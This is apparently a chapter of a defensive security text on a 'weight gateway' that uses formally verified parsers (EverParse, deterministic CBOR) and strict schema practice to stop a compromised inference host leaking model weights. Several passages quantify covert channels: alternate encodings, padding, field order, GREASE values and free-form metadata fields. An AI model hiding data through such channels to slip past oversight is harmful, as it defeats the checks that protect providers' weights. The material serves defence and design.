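The parser behind Cloudflare's 2017 leak worked for years despite a missing instruction. Tests can miss such a flaw because they try only some inputs, and a hostile host can try the others. A formal proof covers every input. It is a mathematical argument, checked step by step by a computer, that a program always meets its specification. Such a proof takes far too much work for most software, but it is more practical for a parser of a small fixed format because the specification is short.

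EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, does most of that work automatically. An engineer describes a message format, and EverParse generates C code that checks messages in that format, along with a proof that the code is correct. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, present a version whose description language, 3D, looks much like C. In 3D, a format for the link between the inference host and the gateway might be:

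```
typedef struct _Token { UINT32 id { id < 128000 }; } Token;

typedef struct _Chunk {
  UINT32 request;
  UINT32 size { size <= 40 };
  Token  tokens[:byte-size size];
} Chunk;
```

A chunk contains the gateway's request number, a size in bytes and up to ten tokens. Each token takes four bytes here because 3D has no built-in three-byte integer. The conditions in braces are part of the format, so a chunk that contains token number 128,000 is invalid.

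EverParse translates a format description into F*, a language for writing programs and proofs together. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, fills in many of the proof steps. EverParse's developers proved general building blocks correct once, such as a parser for one item followed by another. The tool combines these blocks, so the engineer who describes a format doesn't have to write proofs.

### What EverParse proves

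EverParse proves that its code is memory-safe, so it can't run past the end of its input as Cloudflare's parser did. An error of the same kind caused the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that didn't properly check a length field. *EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2019) cites an estimate that Heartbleed exposed up to 55 percent of the most popular websites.

Arithmetic can also make a length check pass when it should fail. In unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, 3 − 5 gives 4,294,967,294, which passes a test for "at least 10". F* rejects a format description that contains such a subtraction unless an earlier condition rules out a negative result.

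EverParse also proves that the code never reads the same byte twice, which matters when someone can change the message during the check. A sender that shares memory with the parser could write a size of 40, wait for the parser to approve it, and change it to 4,000 before the program reads the size again to copy the tokens. The program would then copy 4,000 bytes into a space meant for 40. If the program reads each byte only once, it uses the same size it checked, and later changes have no effect. The example gateway and its host are separate machines, so this guarantee would matter mainly inside the gateway, if the receiver passes token numbers to the writer through shared memory.

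The proof shows that the code accepts exactly the messages that the description allows. The 3D version generates only checking code, but the 2019 version also generates serializers, which write messages. EverParse proves that parsing a message written by these serializers returns the original values. This would rule out the faulty writer described earlier, which let quotation marks in an answer create a new `debug` field, because that message would not parse back to the original answer. However, EverParse handles binary formats, so the customer-facing JSON writer would need its own proof or careful testing.

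### One encoding for each message

A correct parser and serializer can still leave room for hidden data. Suppose a format lets a sender write a number below 256 either as a 0 followed by one byte or as a 1 followed by two bytes. The number 7 is then `00 07` or `01 00 07`. The parser returns 7 in both cases, and the serializer always writes the shorter form. All the guarantees described so far hold, including that parsing a serialized 7 returns 7.

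A compromised host doesn't have to use that serializer. It can hide one bit in each number by writing the short form for a 0 and the long form for a 1. A message with eight numbers then has 2⁸ = 256 versions with the same meaning, enough to carry one byte of the weights. If every token number in a 500-token answer had two encodings, the host could hide 500 bits, about twelve times the 42 that the token checks leave in the example answer. In general, a value with *k* encodings can hide log₂ *k* bits, which is zero only when *k* is 1.

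Ramananandro and colleagues call a parser non-malleable if it accepts at most one byte sequence for each value. In symbols, if the parser *p* accepts both *x* and *y*, then

*p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) implies *x* = *y*.

Non-malleability, which means that each message has only one valid encoding, matters for messages that carry signatures or hashes. Bitcoin identified each payment by a hash of its bytes, so an outsider could rewrite a payment in different bytes with the same meaning, and the network would record it under another identifier. In February 2014, this happened to about 30,000 transactions, which moved 300,000 bitcoins. An inference host would exploit the choice of encoding in its own messages rather than alter someone else's, but non-malleability prevents both.

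Microsoft's blog post *EverParse* gives the equivalent guarantee that parsing a valid message and serializing the result reproduces the message exactly. A gateway checker with this proof can therefore forward the bytes it accepted, because rebuilding them in the same format would not change them.

A gateway that always rebuilds is safer still. Even if its parser wrongly accepted both forms of 7, its writer would produce only one.

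### The Hyper-V virtual switch

Hyper-V is Microsoft's software for running several virtual machines on one physical computer, and its virtual switch carries their network traffic. The switch runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and has to treat messages from a customer's virtual machine as hostile. The gateway has to treat messages from its host in much the same way.

Swamy and colleagues described nearly 100 kinds of message in four protocols. EverParse generated more than 23,000 lines of C from their 5,026 lines of descriptions in 82 seconds on a laptop. When their paper appeared in 2022, this code had been part of the Windows kernel for about a year.

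Microsoft would deploy the parsers only if they added no more than 2 percent to the processor cycles spent on each byte. The parsers met that limit, and in some configurations they were slightly faster than the handwritten code, which had made extra copies of messages to guard against changes in shared memory.

The engineers spent much of their effort working out what the formats were, because some were proprietary and had changed over many years. They also spent substantial time on optimization. Even so, the lead engineer of the network team said EverParse let the team meet deadlines it would otherwise have missed. A provider designing a new format for its own gateway could skip most of the work of figuring out the format.

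A separate team reviewed the security of the new code. Its fuzzing, which fed the code large numbers of random or damaged inputs, found no bugs in the parsers. Several of Microsoft's existing fuzzers stopped being useful because the parsers rejected all their inputs, so the code behind the parsers never ran. An attacker sending malformed messages to that code faces the same obstacle.

Microsoft was evaluating its own product and published only a summary of its speed and security tests. The deployment is still good evidence that verified parsers can work at high speed on hostile input. It is weaker evidence about exfiltration, because the switch checks messages to protect itself and then reads the original bytes, like an import guard.

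### Verified CBOR and CDDL

A provider may prefer a standard format to one of its own. CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation) stores the same kinds of data as JSON in a compact binary form, and CDDL is a language for writing CBOR schemas. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) extends EverParse to both. The resulting tools generate parsers and serializers in C or Rust.

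Ordinary CBOR would be a poor choice for a gateway that forwarded the host's bytes. It lets a sender write the number 17 in five ways, shown here in hexadecimal:

```
11
18 11
19 00 11
1a 00 00 00 11
1b 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 11
```

The choice among the five forms carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Larger numbers have fewer forms, but every token number below 128,000 has at least two. The whole vocabulary has 321,816 forms in total, which adds 1.33 bits per token, or 665 bits to the 8,483 that a 500-token answer can already carry. CBOR maps, which hold named fields, also let the sender choose the order of the fields. Eight fields have 40,320 orders, so the choice of order can carry another 15 bits.

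The CBOR standard defines a stricter version, called deterministic encoding, that requires the shortest form of every number and a fixed order for map entries. Ramananandro and colleagues gave the first proof that this version has exactly one byte sequence for each value. Their parser rejects any other encoding, including lists that don't state their length in advance.

The CDDL tool also looks for ambiguous schemas. For example, the schema `uint / any` accepts either a non-negative integer or anything at all, so 42 fits both halves and a parser might report the wrong one. The tool refuses to generate code for it. A schema for the gateway's chunks could be a single line:

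```
chunk = [uint, [* 0..127999]]
```

This describes a request number followed by a list of token numbers. The gateway would count the tokens itself to enforce the limit of ten.

The verified code took 3.3 microseconds to check and parse a record of eight integers, compared with 1.9 and 3.8 for two widely used unverified libraries. Writing the record took 0.57 microseconds, about twice as long as the other two libraries took, partly because the verified code sorts the fields. The example service handles 100,000 chunks a second, so if parsing a chunk takes about as long as parsing one of these records, parsing would occupy a third of one processor core.

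The tools don't support floating-point numbers or recursive schemas. Neither restriction would limit the gateway much, because it drops log-probabilities and its messages have little nesting. The tools also require deterministically encoded input. This could be a problem on the open internet, where other people's software writes ordinary CBOR, but a provider can make the uncompromised software on its own hosts write the deterministic form.

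The host and the gateway could therefore communicate in deterministic CBOR. For plain text answers, the three-byte token numbers described earlier are still better, because they need less code and each already has only one encoding. CBOR would suit the logs and performance figures that also leave the host, since these have many different fields. Response times could be whole numbers of microseconds to avoid fractions.

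### DARPA's advice on data intake

In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, a paper from the US defence research agency DARPA, Sergey Bratus recommends the same approach for sensor systems. He says developers must describe each format in a machine-readable model, down to the individual bits, and should generate the checking code from that model. The model must also include relationships between fields. For instance, a list's stated length must match its actual length, and an inner object can't be larger than its container.

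Ordinary specifications often list field sizes in a table but describe the relationships between fields in English. A programmer then writes the checks for those relationships by hand, sometimes deep inside the application, where the program may already have acted on the data. The gateway avoids one such check by counting the tokens itself.

Bratus also tells designers to keep formats simple to parse and to treat every deviation as fatal, which supports the gateway's refusal of unknown fields. The paper warns against the common alternative of "sanitizing" a message by removing parts that look dangerous. A filter that deletes the word `debug`, for example, turns `dedebugbug` into `debug`. The gateway instead rebuilds each response from the fully parsed values and never edits the host's text.

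For systems that need high assurance, Bratus rejects handwritten parsers and says that fuzzing and automated searches for coding mistakes are not enough on their own to justify trusting one. Bratus bases this advice on past vulnerabilities and doesn't measure how many bugs generated code avoids, but Microsoft's experience with Hyper-V is consistent with it. Not every generator Bratus lists would suit a gateway. DaeDaLus produces memory-safe parsers for complex formats such as PDF, but according to Ramananandro and colleagues it has no formal proof and doesn't produce serializers, so a gateway's builders would have to write the serializer themselves.

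### What the proofs leave out

EverParse proves that code matches a format description, but the engineer may have described the wrong format. COSE, a standard for signed and encrypted CBOR messages, comes with a schema in CDDL. Ramananandro and colleagues found two places where the schema differed from the standard's text, and had to correct the schema before generating code.

A format description can be accurate and still let a sender hide data. One Hyper-V message allows padding before a table, and the sender can fill it with any bytes. The proof that each value has only one encoding still holds, because the padding counts as part of the value. This is harmless in a switch that only protects itself, but on an inference host, 64 bytes of padding would carry 512 bits past any checker that forwarded what it accepted. In another Hyper-V message, the designers banned padding because it wasted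 space, which also removes a place to hide data. CDDL's `any` and the free-form `kv_transfer_params` field in vLLM are equally risky. Some TLS fields accept unknown values so that later versions can define them, but a gateway's schema should have no such fields.

AI can help engineers write format descriptions. *3DGen* (Fakhoury et al., 2024) used AI agents to produce verified C parsers for 20 internet formats. But a parser can pass verification even if the agent misunderstood what the format is for, so people should still review the description. Letting the model behind the gateway write the description unsupervised would be especially unwise.

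The tools may contain errors. Swamy and colleagues have to trust F*, Z3, the program that translates F* into C, and the part of EverParse that reads 3D descriptions. An ordinary C compiler could also introduce a mistake. CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, reduces that risk. Generating Rust provides a partial second check because the Rust compiler checks memory safety independently.

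Handwritten code around the parser must pass it the correct buffer length and use its results properly. The network card, its driver, and the TCP and encryption software all sit beneath the parser. An attacker who takes over the driver with a hostile packet may not need to get past the parser. Swamy and colleagues have described the TCP header in 279 lines of 3D, but a verified header parser is only a small part of a TCP implementation, which must also manage connections and resend lost data. A simple direct link between the host and the gateway would leave less unverified code.

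The proofs don't limit how long parsing takes, so the gateway still needs its fixed sending schedule. They also don't restrict which of the values permitted by the schema the host can choose, so even a fully verified gateway would let the host send 8,483 bits through its choice of 500 tokens.

### Programmable hardware or verified software

An FPGA, the configurable chip used in some government guards, avoids many of these dependencies. A circuit that checks three-byte numbers needs no operating system, driver or C compiler. It can also take the same number of clock cycles for every token, so the check adds no timing signal. The circuit would be small, and it could be slow by modern standards because the example service sends only three megabytes of token numbers a second. A chip that reads one byte per cycle at 100 megahertz could check 33 times as much.

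Using hardware means trusting the tools that turn a design into a chip configuration and making sure that an attacker can't load a different configuration. The grammar-based FPGA checker described earlier also follows Bratus's rule about generated code.

Verified software is likely to be cheaper than an FPGA design, because it runs on the machine that already serves as the gateway and EverParse is free and open source. An FPGA design requires a board for each protected link, spare boards, and engineers who can design and test circuits. Software is also easier to change. When a new model has a larger vocabulary, the engineer changes one number in the description, regenerates the parser, and tests and installs it like any other update. The circuit needs an equally small change, but engineers must then rebuild the configuration, confirm that the circuit still meets its timing limits, and load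 it onto every board. If the provider has blocked remote updates for security, someone has to visit each machine.

The difficulty of changing a hardware check also protects the weights, since an attacker who breaks into the provider's update system can't quietly loosen it. A provider with many gateways could put only the token range check in hardware, since that check should rarely change, and use verified software for logs and other messages whose fields change more often. A small provider would probably do better to start with software alone.

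## What a schema change costs

Engineers can regenerate a verified parser in minutes. The rest of a schema change takes longer, because the inference host, the gateway and customers' programs must all use the same definition of the new message. Google's Protocol Buffers and the encryption protocol TLS had this problem on a much larger scale, and the solutions used in both would be dangerous in a weight gateway.

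### Protocol Buffers and unknown fields

Protocol Buffers is Google's format for messages between programs. Each field has a number, and a program that reads a field number that isn't in its schema can still work out where the field ends and skip it. If the program forwards the message, it can either drop the skipped bytes or put them back, and version 2 of the format put them back.

In December 2014, *Protobuf Buffers v3.0.0-alpha-1* (Xiao, 2014) announced a version 3 that removed unknown fields. Google wanted to clean up the language before building its new API platform on it, and a simpler language would work with more programming languages. The following April, a user in the same discussion pointed out that when an older client received a message from a newer service, changed one or two fields and sent it back, every field the client didn't know was erased. The reply recommended a field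 mask, a list of the fields to update, so that the server leaves the others alone.

Version 3 of Protocol Buffers, whose first stable release came out on 27 July 2016, initially dropped unknown fields. According to the Protocol Buffers changelog (2017), release 3.4.0 on 14 August 2017 let programs in some languages keep them, although C++ programs still dropped them by default. Release 3.5.0, on 13 November 2017, made keeping them the default in most languages. *RFC-0137* (2021), a design document for Google's Fuchsia operating system, gives two reasons for the reversal. Programs often read a message, modify it and write it back, and many systems have intermediary servers that pass messages between newer programs.

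A protocol-break gateway is an intermediary server, so the new default did what the gateway exists to prevent. A C++ gateway built in 2016 that parsed each response and serialized the result would have dropped a `debug` field without any code to do so. After an upgrade to 3.5.0, the same code would have forwarded the field, and tests that looked only at the permitted fields would still have passed. With a megabyte in each `debug` field, the example service would have sent out a one-terabyte model in just over eight minutes.

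The maintainers warned users of the Go version, in *Upcoming Go protobuf release* (Tsai, 2018), that the change could cause trouble if they relied on dropping unknown fields for security. Tsai named a function that drops those fields explicitly, and pointed out that the specification had never guaranteed the old behaviour. A gateway's builders could call that function, but it is safer to copy each permitted value into a new, empty message. If somebody forgets to copy a value, a customer loses a field, but if somebody forgets to call the function, every unknown field gets through.

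Switching to JSON doesn't guarantee the old behaviour of dropping unknown fields either. According to Protocol Buffers' *ProtoJSON Format*, the JSON form doesn't support unknown fields. But in March 2024, *Support unknown json data and add internal set/clear field methods* (Biggs, 2024) changed the Dart library to store unknown JSON data and write it back out, again to keep clients from losing fields they don't recognize.

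Fuchsia's designers made the opposite choice in 2021, when they decided that their message format would discard unknown data instead of preserving it. Hardly anyone had used the feature, and it let programs pass arbitrary bytes through components that couldn't interpret them. Once those components discard unknown data, the schema shows accurately what can cross between them, which makes the system easier to audit. Fuchsia could do this because its programs mostly communicate without intermediaries. A weight gateway is an intermediary, but it still has to discard unknown data and accept the inconvenience that Google's other users refused.

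### TLS 1.3 and the devices that rejected it

When a browser opens a TLS connection, it sends the newest version it supports, and the server should reply with the newest version they both support. A server that supported only TLS 1.2 could therefore have answered a TLS 1.3 browser with 1.2, but many disconnected instead. *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* (Sullivan, Cloudflare, December 2017) puts the failure rate above 3 percent in many measurements.

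Browsers had run into the same fault when TLS 1.2 was new, and had retried with successively older versions until one worked. An attacker on the network could fake the failures and force both sides back to SSL 3.0, which had a serious flaw that researchers published in 2014. Browser makers didn't want to bring the retries back, so in TLS 1.3 the browser labels its first message as version 1.2 and puts the real list of versions in an extension, an optional field that older servers ignore.

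This worked with most servers, but not with middleboxes, the devices that companies and mobile networks use to inspect traffic. In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and far more connections failed than expected. Some middleboxes required fields that had been in the protocol for 20 years but that TLS 1.3 had removed. That October, Eric Rescorla, who edited the TLS 1.3 standard, reported the added failure rates to its working group: minimal at Facebook, about 1.5 percent for Firefox and 3.4 percent for Chrome. The companies had tested different users by different methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

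The designers then put several of the missing fields back, although the new protocol didn't need them. Cloudflare explains that they also put a bogus value in the obsolete session number field so that a new connection looked like a resumed old one. The table shows the share of connections that succeeded, using figures from Sullivan's article.

| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, before the disguise | 97.8% | 96.1% |
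| Chrome to Gmail, before the disguise | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox, with the disguise | 98.42% | 98.37% |
| Chrome, with the disguise | 98.6% | 98.8% |

Chrome and Firefox could then turn on TLS 1.3 by default. Cloudflare's servers had supported it since September 2016, but in December 2017 it accounted for only 0.06 percent of connections to Cloudflare's sites. By the following May, that share had risen to between 5 and 6 percent.

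An engineer who can't wait for a strict gateway's schema to change may use the same kind of disguise and put new data in an old field, for instance by wrapping the model's reasoning in tags inside `content`. The token limit still applies there, so the host can't leak any more than before, but the schema no longer describes the message accurately. Copying the bogus session number would be worse, because a field that must contain arbitrary bytes and that no legitimate program reads is an ideal place to hide weights.

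#### GREASE

The security engineer Adam Langley, whom Sullivan cites, compares an unused option in a protocol to a hinge that rusts because people rarely open the door. As a remedy, *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves some values, such as the extension number 0x0A0A, that will never mean anything. A browser includes a few of them at random in its first message. A correct server ignores them, and a faulty one fails while its developers are still testing it.

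Sullivan notes that GREASE tests servers but not middleboxes. It also can't find a server that rejects one particular number. For example, some printers used a security library that had taken extension number 40 for an experiment. They couldn't handle TLS 1.3, which used the same number for something else.

GREASE would open a covert channel on the link from an inference host, because the choice among 16 reserved extension numbers carries four bits and the extension's contents can be anything. The gateway can still use the idea safely with customers by adding a meaningless field to one response in a thousand, so that they find out early whether their programs reject new fields. The gateway has to choose the responses and the field's contents without any input from the host.

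### Strict and tolerant receivers

An old rule of internet design is that programs should be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that tolerating faulty messages does damage in the long run. For example, some widely used servers closed the connection if a browser's first TLS message ended with an empty extension. Browser makers started putting something else last, so the fault in effect became part of the protocol.

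Thomson and Schinazi see two stable outcomes. A faulty new program fails immediately when most receivers are strict, so its developers fix it. When most are tolerant, faulty programs spread, and every later program has to accommodate them. Thomson and Schinazi prefer strictness if the specification is clear and people can update the software in time. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that the advice applies everywhere.

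The link between the host and the gateway meets both conditions, since the provider writes the specification and can update both machines. The TLS middleboxes belonged to thousands of organizations, and nobody could update them together. A neglected gateway could still become the same kind of obstacle, for example if the engineers who understood its schema leave. On the customers' side, the provider controls only the gateway, so removing or renaming a field there will break customer programs that the provider cannot fix.

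Thomson and Schinazi also recommend sending a detailed error to whoever made the mistake. A gateway can do this by recording the violated rule in an internal log for the host's engineers, without telling customers anything.

### Ten changes to inference APIs in 2025

The work of maintaining a fixed schema depends on how often the response format changes. OpenAI added a `function_call` field to its chat responses in June 2023 so that models could use tools, and replaced it with `tool_calls` that November. A strict gateway would have needed two schema changes in five months for one feature.

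The next table lists ten of the better-known changes from 2025 at OpenAI, at Anthropic, which has its own response format, and in vLLM.

| When | Change | What a hostile host could fill |
|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic adds citations to answers | quotations and their positions |
| Early 2025 | vLLM adds `reasoning_content` | a second text field |
| February | Anthropic adds thinking blocks | reasoning text and an opaque signature |
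| March | OpenAI introduces the Responses API | a new message layout |
| March | OpenAI adds web citations to chat responses | page titles and addresses |
| May | Anthropic adds web search results | titles, addresses and encrypted text |
| May | Anthropic adds `refusal` as a stop reason | one more permitted word |
| August | OpenAI adds tool calls with free-text input | text |
| September | Anthropic adds a stop reason for a full context window | one more permitted word |
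| Late 2025 | vLLM renames `reasoning_content` to `reasoning` | nothing new |

A gateway that checks JSON from the host would have needed a new schema for each of these, even the renaming. But no provider has to follow all three formats. The example service uses OpenAI's format and runs vLLM, so five of the ten changes would have affected it, or about one every ten weeks. The real number was probably higher, because the list leaves out smaller changes such as extra figures in the token counts. The additions also continued, and by 2026 OpenAI's reference page listed a `moderation` field.

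Some of these fields could leak much more data than others. A new stop reason adds at most a fraction of a bit. Anthropic's signature is a long string that customers return with their next request so the service can confirm that its model wrote the reasoning. It looks random, and a gateway without the key couldn't distinguish it from a piece of the model's weights. The gateway would have to hold the key and produce the signature itself. Similarly, for a citation from a customer's own document, it could accept only the start and end positions and copy the quotation from the request.

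None of the example service's five changes would have required a change to the host-facing check in a gateway that receives token numbers. Reasoning and tool calls arrive as tokens, a machine other than the host can do the web searches, and the other two changes affect only what customers see. Engineers would still have had to change the part that writes customers' messages. Mistakes there are less serious, because that part does not add to the leakage limit as long as it uses only the tokens and the gateway's own records.

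### Adding a reasoning field

Suppose the example service introduces a model that writes up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, and customers want to read it. The gateway could let a parser find the reasoning among the tokens, but a parser with the wrong settings would mix it into the answer without reporting an error. The provider decides to have the host label each chunk. In the description language used earlier, the new format is:

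```
typedef struct _ChunkV2 {
  UINT32 request;
  UINT32 part { part >= 1 && part <= 2 };   // 1 = reasoning, 2 = answer
  UINT32 size { size <= 40 };
  Token  tokens[:byte-size size];
} ChunkV2;
```

The change then goes through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** The product team explains why customers need the field and proposes a maximum length. The model team confirms that 1,000 tokens is usually enough.
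2. **Schema entry.** The host and gateway teams agree on the definition above and on two rules it can't express, because it describes only one chunk at a time. Reasoning must come before the answer, and each part has its own token limit.
3. **Capacity estimate.** The security team works out how much more data a compromised host could send, and accepts the increase or asks for a lower limit.
4. **Review.** An engineer who didn't write the definition looks for padding, optional parts and values with more than one encoding. The security team has to approve the result.
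5. **Parser.** The gateway team regenerates the parser and changes the handwritten code that enforces the two extra rules and writes the `reasoning` field for customers.
6. **Tests.** A deliberately hostile test host sends a third label, a 1,001st reasoning token, and reasoning after the answer has begun. The gateway team also reruns every older test, because Cloudflare's leak came from a parser nobody thought had changed.
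7. **Release.** Operations installs the new format on the gateways and hosts, and then uses it for one percent of requests, ten percent and finally all of them. The support team tells customers about the new field before the first stage.

The capacity estimate uses the same method as before. At 16.97 bits per token, 1,000 reasoning tokens add 16,966 bits to the 8,483 in a 500-token answer, so each response can carry three times as much. Without token checks, an attacker using the whole service could send out 100 gigabytes in a little over four hours instead of 13. With the checks, it would take about 37 days instead of 110, if reasoning tokens leave the attacker as much freedom as answer tokens do. The verification server would also have to check three times as many tokens in each response it samples, and any cap on the link between host and gateway would have to rise to match.

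Without the rule about order, the host could mix 100 reasoning chunks and 50 answer chunks in any sequence. The sequence alone could then carry about 134 bits, more than three times the 42 bits that the token checks leave in an answer.

The sending schedule also delays the answer. At ten tokens every 0.4 seconds, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 40 seconds to send, and the answer starts only after that. A limit of 300 tokens would shorten the delay to 12 seconds and raise the capacity by 60 percent instead of 200 percent. A lower limit therefore benefits both the product and security teams, though they care about it for opposite reasons.

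#### What breaks if the host changes first

If someone installs a host that sends only the new format while the gateway still parses the old one, the gateway reads the label as the size. A reasoning chunk then appears to contain one byte of tokens and an answer chunk two bytes. A token takes four bytes, so the gateway rejects both chunks. At full volume, the gateway would block 1.2 million answers in ten minutes. These rejections could also take every updated host out of service, because the gateway treats them as signs of an attack.

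The labels are 1 and 2 partly to guarantee these refusals. If the designers had used 0 for reasoning, the old gateway would have accepted an empty chunk and read the rest as the start of another. In a full chunk, it would then have read the real size, 40, as a request number and the next value, a token number, as the size. Token numbers are usually too large to be valid sizes, so the gateway would probably still have refused. But if the token number was small enough, the gateway could have delivered part of one customer's response to another.

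Both problems disappear if each host keeps using the old format until the gateway requests the new one. The gateway starts every request, so it can specify the version. Operators can then update the gateway and hosts in either order, and roll back by having the gateway request the old version again. The host must never choose the version, because the choice would let it send an extra bit of information.

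The gateway also shouldn't retry in the old format after a failure, the way browsers once retried with older versions of TLS. A compromised host could fail on purpose to make the gateway use an older parser with a known flaw. An engineer should decide whether to go back to the old format.

If a change like this takes three engineers two weeks each, five changes a year take 30 weeks of work, over half of one person's working year. That estimate is a guess, and the first few changes would probably take longer. A large provider would hardly notice the salary expense. The delay to each product launch is more serious, and it will make people look for a way around the schema.

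### The free-form field

The easiest way to avoid repeated schema changes is to add a `metadata` field that accepts any text. This takes one more schema change, after which every team can add what it likes without approval.

In *Forced serialization/deserialization of unknown fields in proto3 messages*, Ong (2016) wanted to attach extra labels to messages, but version 3 of Protocol Buffers discarded unknown fields at the time. A maintainer suggested adding a field of raw bytes or a standard type called `Any`, which can hold a message of any type. Ong didn't want to add a field to hundreds of message types and went back to version 2. The maintainer's suggestion was reasonable for a company without a hostile sender.

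On an inference host, adding a 1,000-character `metadata` field would cancel most of the protection. Even if the schema allowed only the 95 printable ASCII characters, the field could carry about 6,570 bits, or 6.6 per character. That is somewhat less than the 8,483 bits that unverified tokens can carry, but over 150 times the 42 bits that remain after verification. The token checks don't work on this field because the model didn't generate its contents, so there is nothing to compare them with. With such a field in every response, the time needed to steal 100 gigabytes through a verified gateway would fall from 110 days to about 17 hours.

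A length limit reduces the amount of data the field can carry only in proportion to its length, so ten characters can still carry 66 bits. Encrypting the field or restricting it to internal use doesn't help if the gateway still forwards it to customers.

Most requests for such a field can be met in a safer way. If engineers want to know which machine produced a response, the gateway can record it. The gateway can take customers' own labels from the request. For short notes from the host, such as a warning that the model's knowledge may be out of date, the schema can list 16 permitted messages and let the host send a number from 0 to 15, which carries four bits. Debugging data should go to an internal system over its own link with its own schema, never in a customer's response.

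### Dropping, refusing and retiring fields

A gateway can refuse a message that contains an unknown field, or it can drop the field and count it. Both prevent the field's contents from passing through the gateway. Refusal needs less code because the parser can stop at the first unknown field. To drop a field, the parser has to find where it ends, which in JSON may mean reading nested objects that an attacker designed.

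Dropping unknown fields keeps the service running after a harmless host update, but it can change what a message means. If a new host adds `"partial":true` when it has sent only half an answer, a gateway that drops the field will present that half as complete. Fuchsia's designers considered letting a sender mark certain fields as important, so that a receiver that didn't know them would have to fail. They also distinguished tables from unions, which hold one of several alternatives. A program may drop an unknown field from a table and send the rest, but it can't send on a union whose contents it didn't recognize. A gateway could likewise drop unknown details and refuse unknown kinds of message.

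The gateway also has to act on the count. A host that can send unknown fields without losing any responses can keep testing the gateway for flaws. If the gateway drops unknown fields, it should raise an alarm on the first one from any host that isn't part of a planned update.

Versioned schemas avoid the choice for planned changes, because the gateway requests only versions it can parse. But each version still in use needs its own parser and tests. Ten successive versions give ten formats, far fewer than the 1,024 possible if customers could switch ten optional features on separately.

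In a weight gateway, it is better to make every field required and publish a new version when the list of fields changes, because an optional field lets the host send a bit by including or omitting it. This departs from Protocol Buffers' *Proto Best Practices*, which warns designers never to add a required field because nobody knows how long a message type will last. The guide's warnings against changing a field's type or reusing its number still apply, since an old parser could misread the new value.

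Fields also tend to stay after people stop needing them. With an expiry date, someone has to argue for keeping a field, instead of leaving it there because removing it might upset a customer. When the date passes, it should block the next schema version until the field's owner renews or removes the field, but it shouldn't change how a running gateway behaves. Customers need notice before the new version goes out.

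| Remedy | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the message | simple parsing, immediate attention to faults | an uncoordinated update causes an outage |
| Drop the field and count it | answers continue after a harmless update | more parsing, possible changes of meaning |
| Versioned schemas | planned changes and quick rollback | several parsers to maintain |
| Expiry dates | removal of old fields | regular reviews, notice to customers |

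For customers' answers, the provider should probably combine versioned schemas with refusal, because the format on that link is tiny and rarely needs to change. Dropping and counting is the better default for logs and performance figures, because software updates often add fields to them and no customer is waiting for the result.
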